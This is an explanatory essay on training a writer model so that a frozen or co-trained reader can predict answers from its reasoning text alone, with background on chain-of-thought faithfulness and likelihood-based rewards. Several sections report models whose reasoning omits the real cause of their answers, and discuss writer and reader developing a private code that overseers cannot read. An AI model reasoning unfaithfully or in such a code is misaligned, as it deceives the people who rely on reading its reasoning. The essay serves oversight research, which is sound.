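# Training a model to write reasoning that a frozen reader can answer from

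## Background: reasoning text, answer likelihood, and the writer and reader

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and it writes by drawing one piece after another according to those probabilities. These models answer many questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning text.

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) train a language model, the writer, to produce reasoning text that another language model, the reader, can use. The writer is given a question and produces a short text. The reader is given only that text, without the question, and predicts the answer. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and score, then adjusts the writer according to the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer.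 In the group's earlier versions, including Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2025), the reader is a frozen copy of the original model, so its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change. In the 2026 version, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, the writer and reader share one set of weights, which training changes.

### Why reasoning text can be decorative

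People who oversee AI systems might catch faulty logic, bias or an intention to deceive by reading a model's reasoning before its answer does any harm. This matters most in settings such as medicine, where someone must decide whether to rely on the output. But it only works if the answer comes from the reasoning, and the usual setup doesn't ensure that. The model writes its reasoning, then predicts the answer with access to both the question and the reasoning. If it can already work out the answer internally from the question, it can ignore what it wrote.

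In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing features to prompts. One was a user's opinion, in which the user claims to believe a randomly picked option and asks what the model thinks, a wording that *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reused. In the 2023 study, the answers shifted towards the bias, while the reasoning gave some other justification and didn't mention the bias.

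Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used prompts without planted biases. They cut short or corrupted the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model and checked whether its answer changed. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. This is probably because the model could answer more of the science questions without reasoning. It got 96% of the easiest set right that way, against 28% of the algebra problems. Larger models also relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one did.

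Both findings concern models that nobody had specifically trained to reason. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which write at length before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for twelve open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are approximate, since Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but that is far too little to explain the fifty-point spread between models.

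Whether a model relies on its reasoning text to answer depends largely on how hard the question is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted single steps in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model without special reasoning training. The model followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks. The two sets received different kinds of corruption, but the gap remained when Jia and Mu used matching kinds. On harder mathematics, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that erasing the reasoning lowers the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Even then, much of the text may have little effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026)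 found that three recent reasoning models settle on their answer, on average, nearer the midpoint of the reasoning than its end, and that the remaining text barely changes it.

Reasoning text sometimes has no effect on the model's answer, and an overseer cannot tell from reading it whether it did. One remedy is to have the model write a program and let a computer run it, as Lyu and colleagues did in 2023, but this works only for problems that can be translated into code. Another would be to reward the model for reporting its internal process accurately, but nobody has an independent record of that process to check the report against, a limitation that Lanham and colleagues concede for their own tests. Viteri and colleagues settle for a weaker property, informativeness, which is roughly how much the text helps a reader predict the answer. Its practical advantage is that it can be measured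 from inputs and outputs alone.

### Answer likelihood, and learning from a score

Models handle text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Mistral 7B, the model in the group's early arithmetic experiments, treats each digit as a token, so that the number 108 takes three. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it. If a reader gives the three digits 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, it gives the answer 0.648. Such products shrink fast as answers get longer, and researchers therefore take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

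ln P(108) = ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 ≈ −0.43

This is a log-probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Certainty corresponds to 0 nats, an even chance to about −0.69, and one chance in a thousand to about −6.9. A gain of one nat multiplies the probability by e, roughly 2.72. The best possible code uses −ln p nats (about 1.44 bits each) to encode an outcome of probability p, so a reasoning text that raises the log-probability of the answer by three nats shortens the message needed to send the answer afterwards by three nats.

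The answer likelihood is the probability the reader assigns to the tokens of the correct answer, usually expressed as a logarithm. It is a finer measure than marking the answer right or wrong. If a text raises the correct answer's probability from 1% to 10%, the log-likelihood increases by 2.3 nats, even though the reader would probably still answer wrongly.

To turn such a number into training, reinforcement learning of text repeats a simple cycle: sample, score, make high scorers likelier. The model writes several texts, a rule gives each a score, and an update shifts the weights so that the tokens of the better texts become more probable. Nobody has to supply a model solution. The usual objective, in the form that Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, set down, is

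J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the text that the model with weights θ writes, R its score, and E the average over prompts and texts. The last term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the model's distribution over texts, π_θ, has moved from that of a reference model, π_ref, usually the model before training, and β sets the price of moving.

The reader's probability is a smooth function of its inputs, but ordinary gradients do not pass through the discrete step of choosing a token, so training uses trial and score. In their 2024 version, Viteri and colleagues considered passing the model's internal vectors to the next step instead of words. This would have let gradients through, but the reasoning would no longer have been in natural language.

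### One problem, from question to update

The appendix to the 2026 paper by Viteri and colleagues contains a worked example from GSM8K. The largest frog can weigh ten times as much as the smallest, and the largest frog weighs 120 pounds. How much more does it weigh than the smallest? The answer is 108.

The writer, here a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from near the end of training, receives this question and produces its reasoning text. The text restates that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, divides to get 12, subtracts to get 108, and ends by giving the difference as 108 pounds. For comparison, the untrained model writes a text on the same question, called the baseline text. The baseline text has two numbered steps and ends after setting up the equation 10x = 120.

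Next, the reader receives a text with the question removed. With the trained writer's text, it only has to find the 108. The baseline text is missing more than a line of arithmetic. The reader can solve the equation and get 12, but it has no particular reason to go on to 108 because nothing in the text indicates that the question asked for a difference. The writer therefore has to convey what the question was as well as how to solve it.

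The score is the answer's log-probability after the trained writer's text minus its log-probability after the baseline text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader assigns the answer 108 a probability of 0.9 after the trained writer's text and 0.05 after the baseline. The log-probabilities are −0.11 and −3.00, so the score is 2.89 nats. The update then makes the text more likely if its score is high relative to the other texts in its batch. In the frozen-reader versions, the update changes only the writer. In the 2026 version, the writer and reader share weights, so the update also trains the model to predict answers from such texts.

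"Markovian" comes from probability theory, where a process has the Markov property if its future depends only on its present state and not on earlier ones. Here the reasoning text is the state, and the reader predicts the answer from that text alone. The non-Markovian control is trained in much the same way, except that the reader also sees the question.

Aghajohari and colleagues use the same word for a scheme meant to reduce the computation that long reasoning requires. Their model thinks in chunks of, for instance, 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the system clears the context and restarts the model with the original question and the last few thousand tokens of its thinking. This saves much of the computation for attention, the mechanism these models use to look back over their context, because that computation grows with the square of the context's length. At an average of about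 96,000 thinking tokens, they estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 chip, compared with 27 months for standard training. But every chunk still sees the question, and the model is scored on whether its final answer is correct, so the carried-over text doesn't have to be sufficient by itself.

### Sufficient, load-bearing, legible, faithful

Discussions of reasoning text often conflate four properties that can be distinguished in the frog problem. One is sufficiency. A text is sufficient if a reader can get the answer from it without seeing the question. The trained writer's text is sufficient, but the baseline text most likely is not.

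A text, or a step in it, is load-bearing if corrupting it changes the answer. Suppose someone changes the division in the trained text to 120 / 10 = 15. The last sentence still gives 108, so a reader that copies the last number will still answer 108. A text can therefore be load-bearing even if one of its steps is not.

A text is legible if readers other than the one training shaped it for, including people, can understand it. The frog text is clearly legible. A text containing only the number 108 would also be legible, sufficient and load-bearing, but it would explain nothing.

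Faithfulness is the most demanding of the four. Lanham and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which a faithful text "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The writer may have divided and then subtracted, as in its text, or it may have reached 108 by some internal shortcut and written the school method afterwards because such texts score well. The text would look the same in both cases. There is evidence that a model can have its answer before its text reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could decode the final answer from the internal activations of two large reasoning models well before a monitor reading the text could name it, especially on easy recall questions.

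By design, the reader cannot see the question, so whatever it learns about this particular problem comes from the text. It can still use its general knowledge, and it can guess on a four-option question, but it cannot solve the problem from the original wording. Viteri and colleagues go further in their 2025 version and hold that changing the text necessarily changes the prediction. The idle division in the frog example shows that this is too strong. The bottleneck makes the answer depend on the text as a whole, but does not determine how much it depends on each sentence.

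The reward pushes the text towards sufficiency, but training does not always achieve it. After training, the 2026 model answers only 57.1% of GSM8K questions correctly from its text alone. Training encourages legibility less directly, because no term in the score measures whether a person could follow the text. Viteri and colleagues rely on the KL penalty and the inductive biases of gradient descent (the kinds of solution that this way of training tends to find) to keep the writer from drifting into a private code.

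The scheme does not ensure faithfulness, and the group does not claim that it does. The bottleneck governs how the text leads to the answer, while faithfulness concerns how the writer's computation leads to the text. Jia and Mu draw the same distinction when they limit what their own experiments can establish. With Turpin's biased prompt, for example, the writer could be swayed by the user's opinion and write a plausible case for the wrong option without mentioning the opinion. The reader, working from the text alone, would pick that option. Its answer would depend entirely on the text, but the text would omit the reason the writer favoured the option. In training, this text would score badly because the option is wrong, but a similar text would score well if the user's opinion happened to be right.

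## What can pass through the text bottleneck

In the frog problem, everything the reader learned about the question reached it through a few lines of text. Viteri and colleagues turn this arrangement into a formal definition, which also covers longer exchanges. A Markovian language model, in their sense, is a tuple of five parts:

M = (O, S, π, u, s₁)

- O is the set of observations, the texts that the model receives or has to predict, such as questions and answers.
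- S is the set of states, which here are the possible reasoning texts.
- π is the policy. It assigns a probability π(o | s) to each possible next observation o, and its only input is the current state s.
- u is the state update. Given the current state s and an observation o, it assigns a probability u(s′ | o, s) to each possible next state s′.
- s₁ is the initial state, a fixed prompt.

For a single question, o₁ is the question and o₂ the answer. The update u draws a reasoning text s₂ from the question and the initial prompt, and π predicts the answer from s₂ alone:

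question o₁ → reasoning text s₂ → answer o₂

So u is the writer and π is the reader, although the training objective given earlier used π_θ for the writer, as is usual in reinforcement learning. After each message in a longer exchange, the model writes a new text from its old text and the message, then replies from the new text, which is its only memory of the conversation. Viteri and colleagues describe this extension to dialogue but did not test it.

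The Markov property is a weak requirement, because any process has it if the state contains the whole history. The group noted in its 2024 version that if the state could store every earlier observation, the writer would have little incentive to put the relevant information into its reasoning. The definition constrains the writer only because the state is a text of limited length that it has to write. If the limit is high, the writer can copy the question into the text, and the problem returns.

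### What the bottleneck guarantees

Information theory gives the guarantee an exact form. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces, on average, the uncertainty about Y. According to the data-processing inequality, computing on X cannot increase it: for any function t, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). Let Q be the question, T the reasoning text, A the correct answer and Â the reader's prediction. Then

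I(T; A) ≤ I(Q; A)

I(Q; Â) ≤ I(Q; T)

The upper line holds because the writer does not see the answer, so its text cannot contain more information about the answer than the question does. The lower line holds because the reader does not see the question. If the writer produced the same text for every question, I(Q; T) would be zero, and the reader could do no better than make the same prediction every time.

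Neither line restricts the form the information takes. Encrypting the text, writing it backwards or replacing each word with a number leaves I(Q; T) and I(T; A) unchanged, as long as the change is reversible. For a sum, a copy of the numbers also carries as much information about the answer as a statement of the total, because the numbers determine the total.

### How much a text can hold

A limit on length could still exclude some texts, if it were tight enough. The group's arithmetic task asks for the sum of fifteen numbers from 1 to 99. A number drawn evenly from that range holds log₂ 99 ≈ 6.63 bits, so the question holds

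15 × log₂ 99 ≈ 99 bits

The total lies between 15 and 1,485, which leaves 1,471 possibilities and at most log₂ 1,471 ≈ 10.5 bits. The actual figure is nearer 8.8 bits, because totals bunch around 750. In the 2026 version the writer has 150 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, roughly that of Llama 3.1, the most such a text can hold is

150 × log₂ 128,000 ≈ 2,500 bits

That is about 25 times what the question contains and 240 times what the answer contains. A text would have to look like random tokens to use all of this capacity, but the writer doesn't need that much. Even if every digit is a separate token, the fifteen numbers and their plus signs take fewer than 50 tokens, so there is room to copy them three times. The 2024 set-up left even more room, with 400 tokens of text for at most 70 tokens of question, and Viteri and colleagues concede there that this is "far from being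 a compression of the context".

If the token limit were lower, school-style working would stop fitting long before the question or the answer did. For a model that splits numbers into digits, as Mistral 7B does, a line such as 499 + 44 = 543 takes about eleven tokens, and the fourteen additions take around 150.

The length limit does matter in the group's other main task, continuing Wikipedia articles. The writer reads 200 tokens and writes 50, and the reader predicts the next 100 tokens of the article. The writer can't fit a copy of what it read, so it has to select. It can't write down the answer either, because an article's opening doesn't determine how it continues. The best it can do is pass on information that helps predict the text that follows, such as the subject and the names likely to recur.

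How much information fits within the limit depends on the language the writer uses. If encyclopedia prose holds roughly three bits per token, the passage holds about 600 bits, and 50 tokens of similar prose hold about 150. But 50 arbitrary tokens can hold up to about 850 bits, so a dense enough code could carry the whole passage. A tight limit rewards careful selection, but it also makes a code more valuable relative to plain English.

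### Four texts that could score well

The **bare answer** is the easiest text for a reader, which only has to copy it, but it contains no reasoning. The writer can produce it if it has the answer before it starts writing, whether by working it out while reading, remembering it from training data, or guessing among a few options. The bare answer is also usually the shortest of the four, so a length limit doesn't prevent it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2024 version. Their conceptual argument requires the thing predicted to be much longer than the text, since "otherwise the LM could simply give the answer as the CoT". Their experiments nevertheless use short answers, for practical reasons, and rely on those answers being hard to predict.

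One of the group's samples shows what an untrained Mistral 7B can write when it can't work out the answer. Given fifteen numbers that add up to 1,020, the model lists them again and then gives the sum as 2,314, which is more than any fifteen numbers below 100 can add up to.

A **copied question** can pass through whenever it fits, since copying is easy for a language model. The reader is then in the same position as a model that sees the question and must answer immediately, so copying scores well only if the reader can do that. A copy isn't reasoning, though it can look like reasoning if it sets out the given quantities neatly and stops before solving anything. A summary of a long passage is somewhat better because a person can see which facts the reader had, but it still doesn't show how those facts led to the answer. Some copying is unavoidable, as the frog problem showed.

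**Worked steps** can pass through when the writer can do each step with the earlier ones in view. The reader then finishes the last step or copies the last line. This is the kind of text the scheme is meant to produce, and the only one of the four that is reasoning in the ordinary sense. Two of the group's samples from trained Mistral models show that the steps and the answer can still disagree. In one, the text gives 609 + 95 as 694 instead of 704. The error carries through every later line, and the text reaches 814 instead of the correct total, 824.

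In the other sample, the writer gives 499 + 44 as 553 instead of 543. Four additions later it adds 84 instead of the question's 94, which cancels the error and gives the correct total, 819. The reader was almost certain of 819, with a loss of about 0.0008. We can't tell from the text whether the cancellation was luck or whether the writer had some information about the correct total that did not come from its written sums.

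A **private code** depends on conventions that the writer and reader share and other people don't. With a frozen reader, the writer can only use conventions already in the reader's weights, such as abbreviations, or odd strings that happen to push its predictions the right way. A reader that trains alongside the writer can learn new ones. Whether the text counts as reasoning depends on what it encodes, which might be a full derivation or only the three digits of the total, and an overseer who doesn't know the code cannot tell which.

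An appendix to the 2024 version shows a milder code. Claude 3, a model from Anthropic, compressed the paper's abstract into strings of mostly vowelless fragments and then expanded them again. The gist survived, but "MT", for Markovian Training, came back as "Motivate-Then-Predict". Nobody trained the model to do this. The example doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning would lead a writer to a code, because training starts from ordinary prose and the KL penalty discourages moving away from it. Tests with other readers bear directly on that question.

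The writer can give the bare answer only if it can work out the answer itself, while copying the question works only if the reader can answer it. In the group's set-up, the writer and reader start as the same model, so at first both shortcuts work only on questions that model can answer without written reasoning.

### Whether hard questions force the writer to show its working

Viteri and colleagues give this reply in the 2026 version. They argue that a model cannot compute the answer to a hard question while reading it, so a high reward on hard questions requires intermediate steps in the text. Before a language model writes its first token, it passes the question through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. Each token it writes gives it another pass, with everything written so far as input. The 2024 version makes the matching point about copies,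 that the reader seems unable to add all fifteen numbers in one go even when it can see them.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, provide evidence for this from a similar task. They asked eleven open models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, to add five random four-digit numbers. Accuracy was between 0% and 7.2% when the prompt ended at the equals sign, and between 28.5% and 96.1% when it continued with the correct partial sums, leaving only one addition. Mistral 7B went from 1.5% to 85.2%. Size did not help without the partial sums, and within the Qwen 2.5 family accuracy fell from 7.2% for the smallest model to 0.9% for the largest.

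So neither shortcut works on long sums for models of this size. But the experimenters supplied the partial sums, so the test shows how much correct steps help a model finish, not whether it can produce those steps itself.

The argument is much weaker for easy questions, particularly multiple-choice ones. With four options and no information, a reader gives each a probability of 0.25, which is −1.39 nats. On average, then, no text can add more than 1.39 nats. Suppose a writer that is right 96% of the time without reasoning, like Lanham and colleagues' model on the easiest science questions, simply writes the letter of its choice, and the reader trusts the letter exactly as far as it deserves, spreading the remaining 4% over the other options. The average log-likelihood is then

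0.96 × ln 0.96 + 0.04 × ln(0.04 / 3) ≈ −0.21 nats

A bare answer letter provides about 1.18 of the 1.39 nats available, or 85%, so working could add at most 0.21. On the algebra problems, with five options and that model's 28% accuracy, the same calculation gives a bare letter only about 0.02 of a possible 1.61 nats. The possible reward for showing working is therefore much larger on hard questions than on easy ones, although the bottleneck is the same.

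Whether a question is hard also depends on the model. As models improve, they can answer more questions at sight, and they are no longer under pressure to write steps for those questions. Consistent with this, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their reasoning. Hanna and Corrado's work on sums shows that this does not happen on every task, at least up to 14 billion weights. But a training scheme meant for oversight has to work for the strongest models, which find the fewest questions hard. Viteri and colleagues concede in the 2026 version that the model could compute the answer while it reads. In principle, it could also compute the answer while it writes, since it runs another pass for each new token, whatever the token is, and nothing ties the computation in that pass to the written words.

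Hanna and Corrado also prove a result that suggests the steps may be temporary. In their model, an agent can either act on the world or take a "thought action", which changes only its internal state. They show that an optimal policy never takes thought actions, because thinking earns no reward and delays later reward, which is discounted at every step. An agent that would act well after thinking does better to act that way immediately.

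In one example, an agent in a corridor of ten positions initially walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it no longer switches when it is close to the goal, and after ten it never switches. Thinking helped only because the agent's starting policy already contained a better way of acting.

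In the Markovian scheme, the reader sees only the text, so training cannot remove the text entirely. It could still remove the intermediate steps and leave only the answer. But the proof does not directly apply here, for two reasons. It assumes that the agent can learn the best action in every situation, while a network of fixed depth may be unable to add fifteen numbers without intermediate steps, whatever its weights. It also relies on discounting, whereas the Markovian writer is not penalized for using its tokens (in the 2024 version every text had exactly 400), so intermediate steps that do no harm can stay.

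In Hanna and Corrado's experiment, a small transformer moving around a five-by-five grid continued to produce thoughts even with a discount. Thoughts made up about 30% of its actions early in training, and the share levelled off at around 15%, or roughly two thoughts in a fourteen-step episode. Each thought set off one of the two movements the agent had learned beforehand.

### Whether the shortest description is an explanation

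The group's other reply comes from the principle of minimum description length. On this principle, the best account of some data is the one that minimises the length of the account plus the length of whatever is still needed to recover the data from it. Here the account is the reasoning text and the data are the answer:

total length = length of the text + (−log₂ of the reader's probability for the answer)

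Omitting relevant information makes the last term larger, and padding makes the text longer. The 2024 version contains an early form of this idea. Viteri and colleagues argue there that if memory is short enough, the writer will learn to include every token that would affect the answer if changed, and no others.

For a sum, however, the shortest adequate text is the total. It takes at most 10.5 bits and leaves the reader nothing to work out, so adding the steps only makes the text longer. Taken literally, the principle favours the bare answer whenever the writer can produce it. It also depends on space being scarce, which it isn't in the arithmetic task, as the group admits when it says it has yet to show the full potential of compressing reasoning this way. Space is scarce in the Wikipedia task, and the principle does describe what a good writer should do there, but that writer produces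 a selection of useful facts rather than a chain of reasoning.

The account becomes more convincing if we measure a text's length as −ln of the probability that the untrained model would have written it, instead of counting tokens. This uses the untrained model as a code, since every code gives short descriptions to what it treats as likely. The KL penalty approximately equals this length once the writer has settled on a text. Suppose the untrained model gives each of the fourteen correct additions a probability of 0.9 once it has written the ones before. Leaving aside the choice of wording, the working then has a length of 14 × 0.105 ≈ 1.5 nats. If the untrained model has one chance in a thousand of writing the correct total straight away, the bare answer has a length of 6.9 nats. By this measure the steps are the shorter description, even though they take many more tokens, because each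 one follows easily from the last.

With these invented figures, the principle favours an explanation only because the question was hard for the untrained model. If that model would immediately write the correct answer 96% of the time, the bare answer takes only 0.04 nats to encode, and no explanation can shorten that by much. The description-length argument therefore holds for the same questions as the computation argument, and both fail on easy ones.

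### Information that a particular reader can use

Both replies concern what a model can work out, which Shannon's mutual information ignores. It treats the fifteen numbers and their total as equally informative about the answer, as they would be to an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for limited observers. They start from a predictive family V, which is the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule f takes an input x, or no input at all (written ∅), and gives a probability f[x](y) to every outcome y. The uncertainty left for this observer after seeing X is the average loss of the best rule in the family:

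H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

The usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which the input lowers that loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, it can be far less. Xu and colleagues illustrate the gap with a message encrypted with RSA under a known public key. Unlimited computation could recover the plaintext, so the plaintext and the encrypted message have the same mutual information with anything a person might want to predict from them. But for an observer limited to ordinary language processing, the encrypted message has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some.

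Xu and colleagues present this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes that description, on the grounds that processing adds no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The dispute is mostly over wording, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon's measure and doesn't apply to V-information, which is a different measure. The description in *Data Checklist* fits the writer well, since the writer cannot add information about the answer that was not in the question, but can put the information there into a form the reader can use.

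For the fifteen-number sum, the four texts carry the same Shannon information about the total if none contains a mistake, but they are not equally useful to a reader that cannot add fifteen numbers at sight. Suppose that such a reader, seeing the numbers, can narrow the total to a range of 100 equally likely values. Its uncertainty falls from 8.8 bits to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so it has used about 2.2 bits of the information.

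| Text | Shannon information about the total | Information the reader can use |
|---|---|---|
| Copied question | 8.8 bits | about 2.2 bits |
| Worked steps | 8.8 bits | nearly 8.8 bits |
| Bare answer | 8.8 bits | nearly 8.8 bits |
| Private code | 8.8 bits | from none to 8.8 bits, depending on whether the reader knows the code |

Usable information thus separates worked steps from a copy of the question, which mutual information could not do. It measures how well a reader can predict the answer, not whether the text explains it, so it does not separate worked steps from the bare answer or from a code the reader knows.

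The answer likelihood is close to a measurement of usable information, or V-information, but a frozen reader does not quite fit the definition. Xu and colleagues require the observer to be able to ignore its input, which guarantees that V-information is never negative. *Data Checklist* notes that models fine-tuned without freezing any parameters meet this condition. A fully frozen reader is a single rule without that option, so a misleading text can make its predictions worse than no text would. Text can also hurt predictions on individual examples even when it helps on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure that scores one example at a time, where a negative value means that the model would have predicted better without the input. The Markovian reward has a similar form, but uses the untrained writer's text as the baseline instead of an empty input.

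A frozen reader's average loss cannot fall below the true uncertainty about the answer that remains once the text is known. A low loss is therefore reliable evidence that the text contains the information, but a high loss may only mean that this reader could not use it.

Training the reader as well, as the 2026 version does, amounts to enlarging the family V. Xu and colleagues prove that a larger family never leaves more uncertainty than a smaller one it contains. So more texts become usable, including private codes that the frozen reader could not have decoded.

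A weaker reader can answer from fewer kinds of text. Viteri and colleagues suggest in the 2024 version that a less competent model could supply the reward, and copied questions would then earn less reward because such a reader could do less with them. They had hoped that a strong reader might notice and repair slips in the working, making the reward easier to learn from, but they found no significant effect with models of about 7 billion parameters. They also point out that repairing mistakes works against their aim of producing text whose errors change the answer. They raise the possibility of starting training with a strong reader and weakening it as the writer improves. This would not stop the writer from simply stating the answer, which even a very weak reader can copy.

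## The reward: how far the text raises the likelihood of the answer

A frozen reader's log-likelihood depends on the answer as well as on the writer. A reader may give "yes" a fair probability after almost any text, but it will rarely guess the total of fifteen numbers. To measure what training has added, Viteri and colleagues score each text against the baseline text, which the untrained model writes when it receives the same question and an instruction to reason about it:

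R = ln π(answer | text) − ln π′(answer | baseline text)

- π(answer | text) is the probability that the reader gives the correct answer after the trained writer's text.
- π′ is the reader of the baseline text. With a frozen reader, π and π′ are the same model. When training also changes the reader, as in the 2026 version, π′ is the untrained one.

So the answer is e^R times as probable after the trained writer's text as after the baseline text. In a longer exchange, Viteri and colleagues add up these log-probability differences over all the messages. The training objective is the average of R over questions and texts, which measures what they call informativeness.

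Because the reward is relative, a very good text can get a reward close to zero. If the untrained model already writes a full solution to some question, the reader gives the answer a probability near 1 after the baseline text, and the trained writer has almost no room to improve on it. The untrained model also samples its text at random, so an unusually helpful baseline text lowers the reward for whatever the writer produced. For any one question, though, the baseline term does not depend on the writer's weights. Subtracting it affects how training turns rewards into updates, but it does not change the ranking of the writer's possible texts.

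### A three-digit answer

For example, Mistral 7B has to predict the total 824 as three digits. If the reader can learn only that the answer has three digits from the baseline text, each digit gets a probability of 0.1 and the whole answer 0.001, or −6.91 nats. The table shows the reward for four texts against this baseline, using invented round probabilities. Its last column gives the difference in probability instead of log-probability.

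| The reader after the text | Probability of each correct digit | Log-likelihood of 824 | R | Gain in plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain of 824 | 0.99 | −0.03 | 6.88 | 0.969 |
| Half sure of each digit | 0.5 | −2.08 | 4.83 | 0.124 |
| Guessing | 0.1 | −6.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly certain of a wrong total | 0.01 | −13.8 | −6.91 | −0.001 |

The text in the second row gets 4.83 of the 6.91 nats available because it makes the right answer 125 times as probable as guessing does. Yet a reader that sampled its answer from these probabilities would be right only one time in eight. Because the reward is logarithmic, much of it comes from raising the answer's probability while the answer is still unlikely.

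The reward also penalizes confident mistakes. A text can gain at most 6.91 nats over this baseline, but its possible loss is unlimited. If the reader gave each correct digit a probability of 0.001, the log-likelihood would be −20.7.

The score depends on matching digits rather than on how close the numbers are. The trained Mistral in the earlier sample reached 814 instead of 824. A reader that confidently copies 814 might give the 8 a probability of 0.99, the 2 a probability of 0.01, and the final 4 a probability of 0.9. The score is then −4.7 nats, 2.2 better than guessing. A text that ends in 799 when the answer is 800 is off by only one, but no digits match, so its score could fall to about −13.8.

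### Why the signal is weak early in training

Viteri and colleagues ran into several of these problems while developing their 2024 version. They found that the reward gave little partial credit until most additions in a text were right, and that some texts scored worse than guessing.

Suppose that the writer gets each of the fourteen additions right with the same probability and that the reader uses the final total as its answer. If that probability is 70%, fewer than 1% of the writer's texts reach the correct total. The share rises to 23% at 90%, 49% at 95%, and 87% at 99%. Most of the improvement in the writer's arithmetic therefore happens before its totals are often correct.

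With the table's scores for right and wrong totals, the average reward at 90% accuracy is

0.23 × 6.88 + 0.77 × (−6.91) ≈ −3.7 nats

So a writer whose arithmetic is quite good would get a higher reward by leaving the total out and letting the reader guess. Stating the total raises the reward only once the writer gets each addition right slightly more than 95% of the time. In practice the threshold is probably lower, since wrong totals often share digits with the right one. But below it the reward still favours leaving the total out, which works against the behaviour that training is supposed to produce.

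The penalty is this steep because the frozen reader confidently copies the writer's total no matter how often the writer makes arithmetic errors. A reader trained alongside the writer could learn how reliable the totals are and adjust its confidence.

The 2024 version also describes a reward that responds to changes in the text unrelated to the reasoning. The same problem appears in a 2025 version of the arithmetic experiment. After training with the group's preferred method, up to 90% of the texts contained the correct total, yet the average log-probability was only about −0.7 per digit, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Viteri and colleagues attribute the gap to formatting, because the reader spreads probability over many non-digit tokens after the word "Answer:" and is not trained to do otherwise.

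Formatting is a plausible cause but may not be the main one. If 90% of the texts give −0.01 per digit and the other 10% mislead the reader as badly as in the last row of the table, the average is −0.47. A few confident mistakes could account for about two thirds of the shortfall, and formatting for the rest.

R also depends on formatting. If the format doesn't make clear whether a number comes next, a text can earn reward by making that clear, without any reasoning about the sum. The baseline may also be worse than having no text. In the 2025 Wikipedia experiment, the reader predicted 8.2% of the next tokens correctly after the untrained writer's notes and 10.5% after training. Viteri and colleagues estimate that the same model gets 16.9% on that stretch of an article with no context, and suspect that the unusual layout, with notes followed by "Answer:", causes the difference. Training made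 the notes more informative, so R was positive, but the reader still did worse with them than the estimate for an ordinary layout without notes.

In the 2024 version, the group also placed a fixed instruction before the reasoning text, telling the reader to look for flaws in it. The reward is computed from the reader's probabilities, so changing the reader's prompt changes the writer's reward even though the formula stays the same. A reader told to look for flaws should be less certain of a wrong total, which would reduce the penalty for a mistake, but it might also be less certain of correct totals. A prompt also cannot give the reader a skill it lacks, such as the ability to correct mistakes in the working.

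The writer's prompt also affects the outcome by determining which texts the writer tries first. In the 2025 version, the prompt for sums and word problems asks for the kind of text a person can follow, giving the writer a number of tokens "to work through step-by-step". The Wikipedia prompt leaves the form open. It states that the notes will be the only context for the prediction and invites the writer to be creative in its strategy.

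### Logarithm, plain probability, or right and wrong

The 2025 version defines the reward as a difference of log-probabilities, but the step-by-step recipes for its three training methods subtract plain probabilities, and it uses the same symbol for both. This may be a notation error. If the code does subtract plain probabilities, the reward behaves as in the last column of the table, where a confident mistake loses a thousandth and moving from guessing to half-sure gains about an eighth of the maximum. It would hardly penalize wrong totals, but it would also give very little credit for a first small step towards the right one.

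Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) at Meta compared these options directly in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. Unlike in the Markovian set-up, the model that predicts the answer sees the question as well as the reasoning, so nothing forces it to use the reasoning. The same model also writes the reasoning and changes throughout training, so it can learn to express uncertainty, which a frozen reader cannot.

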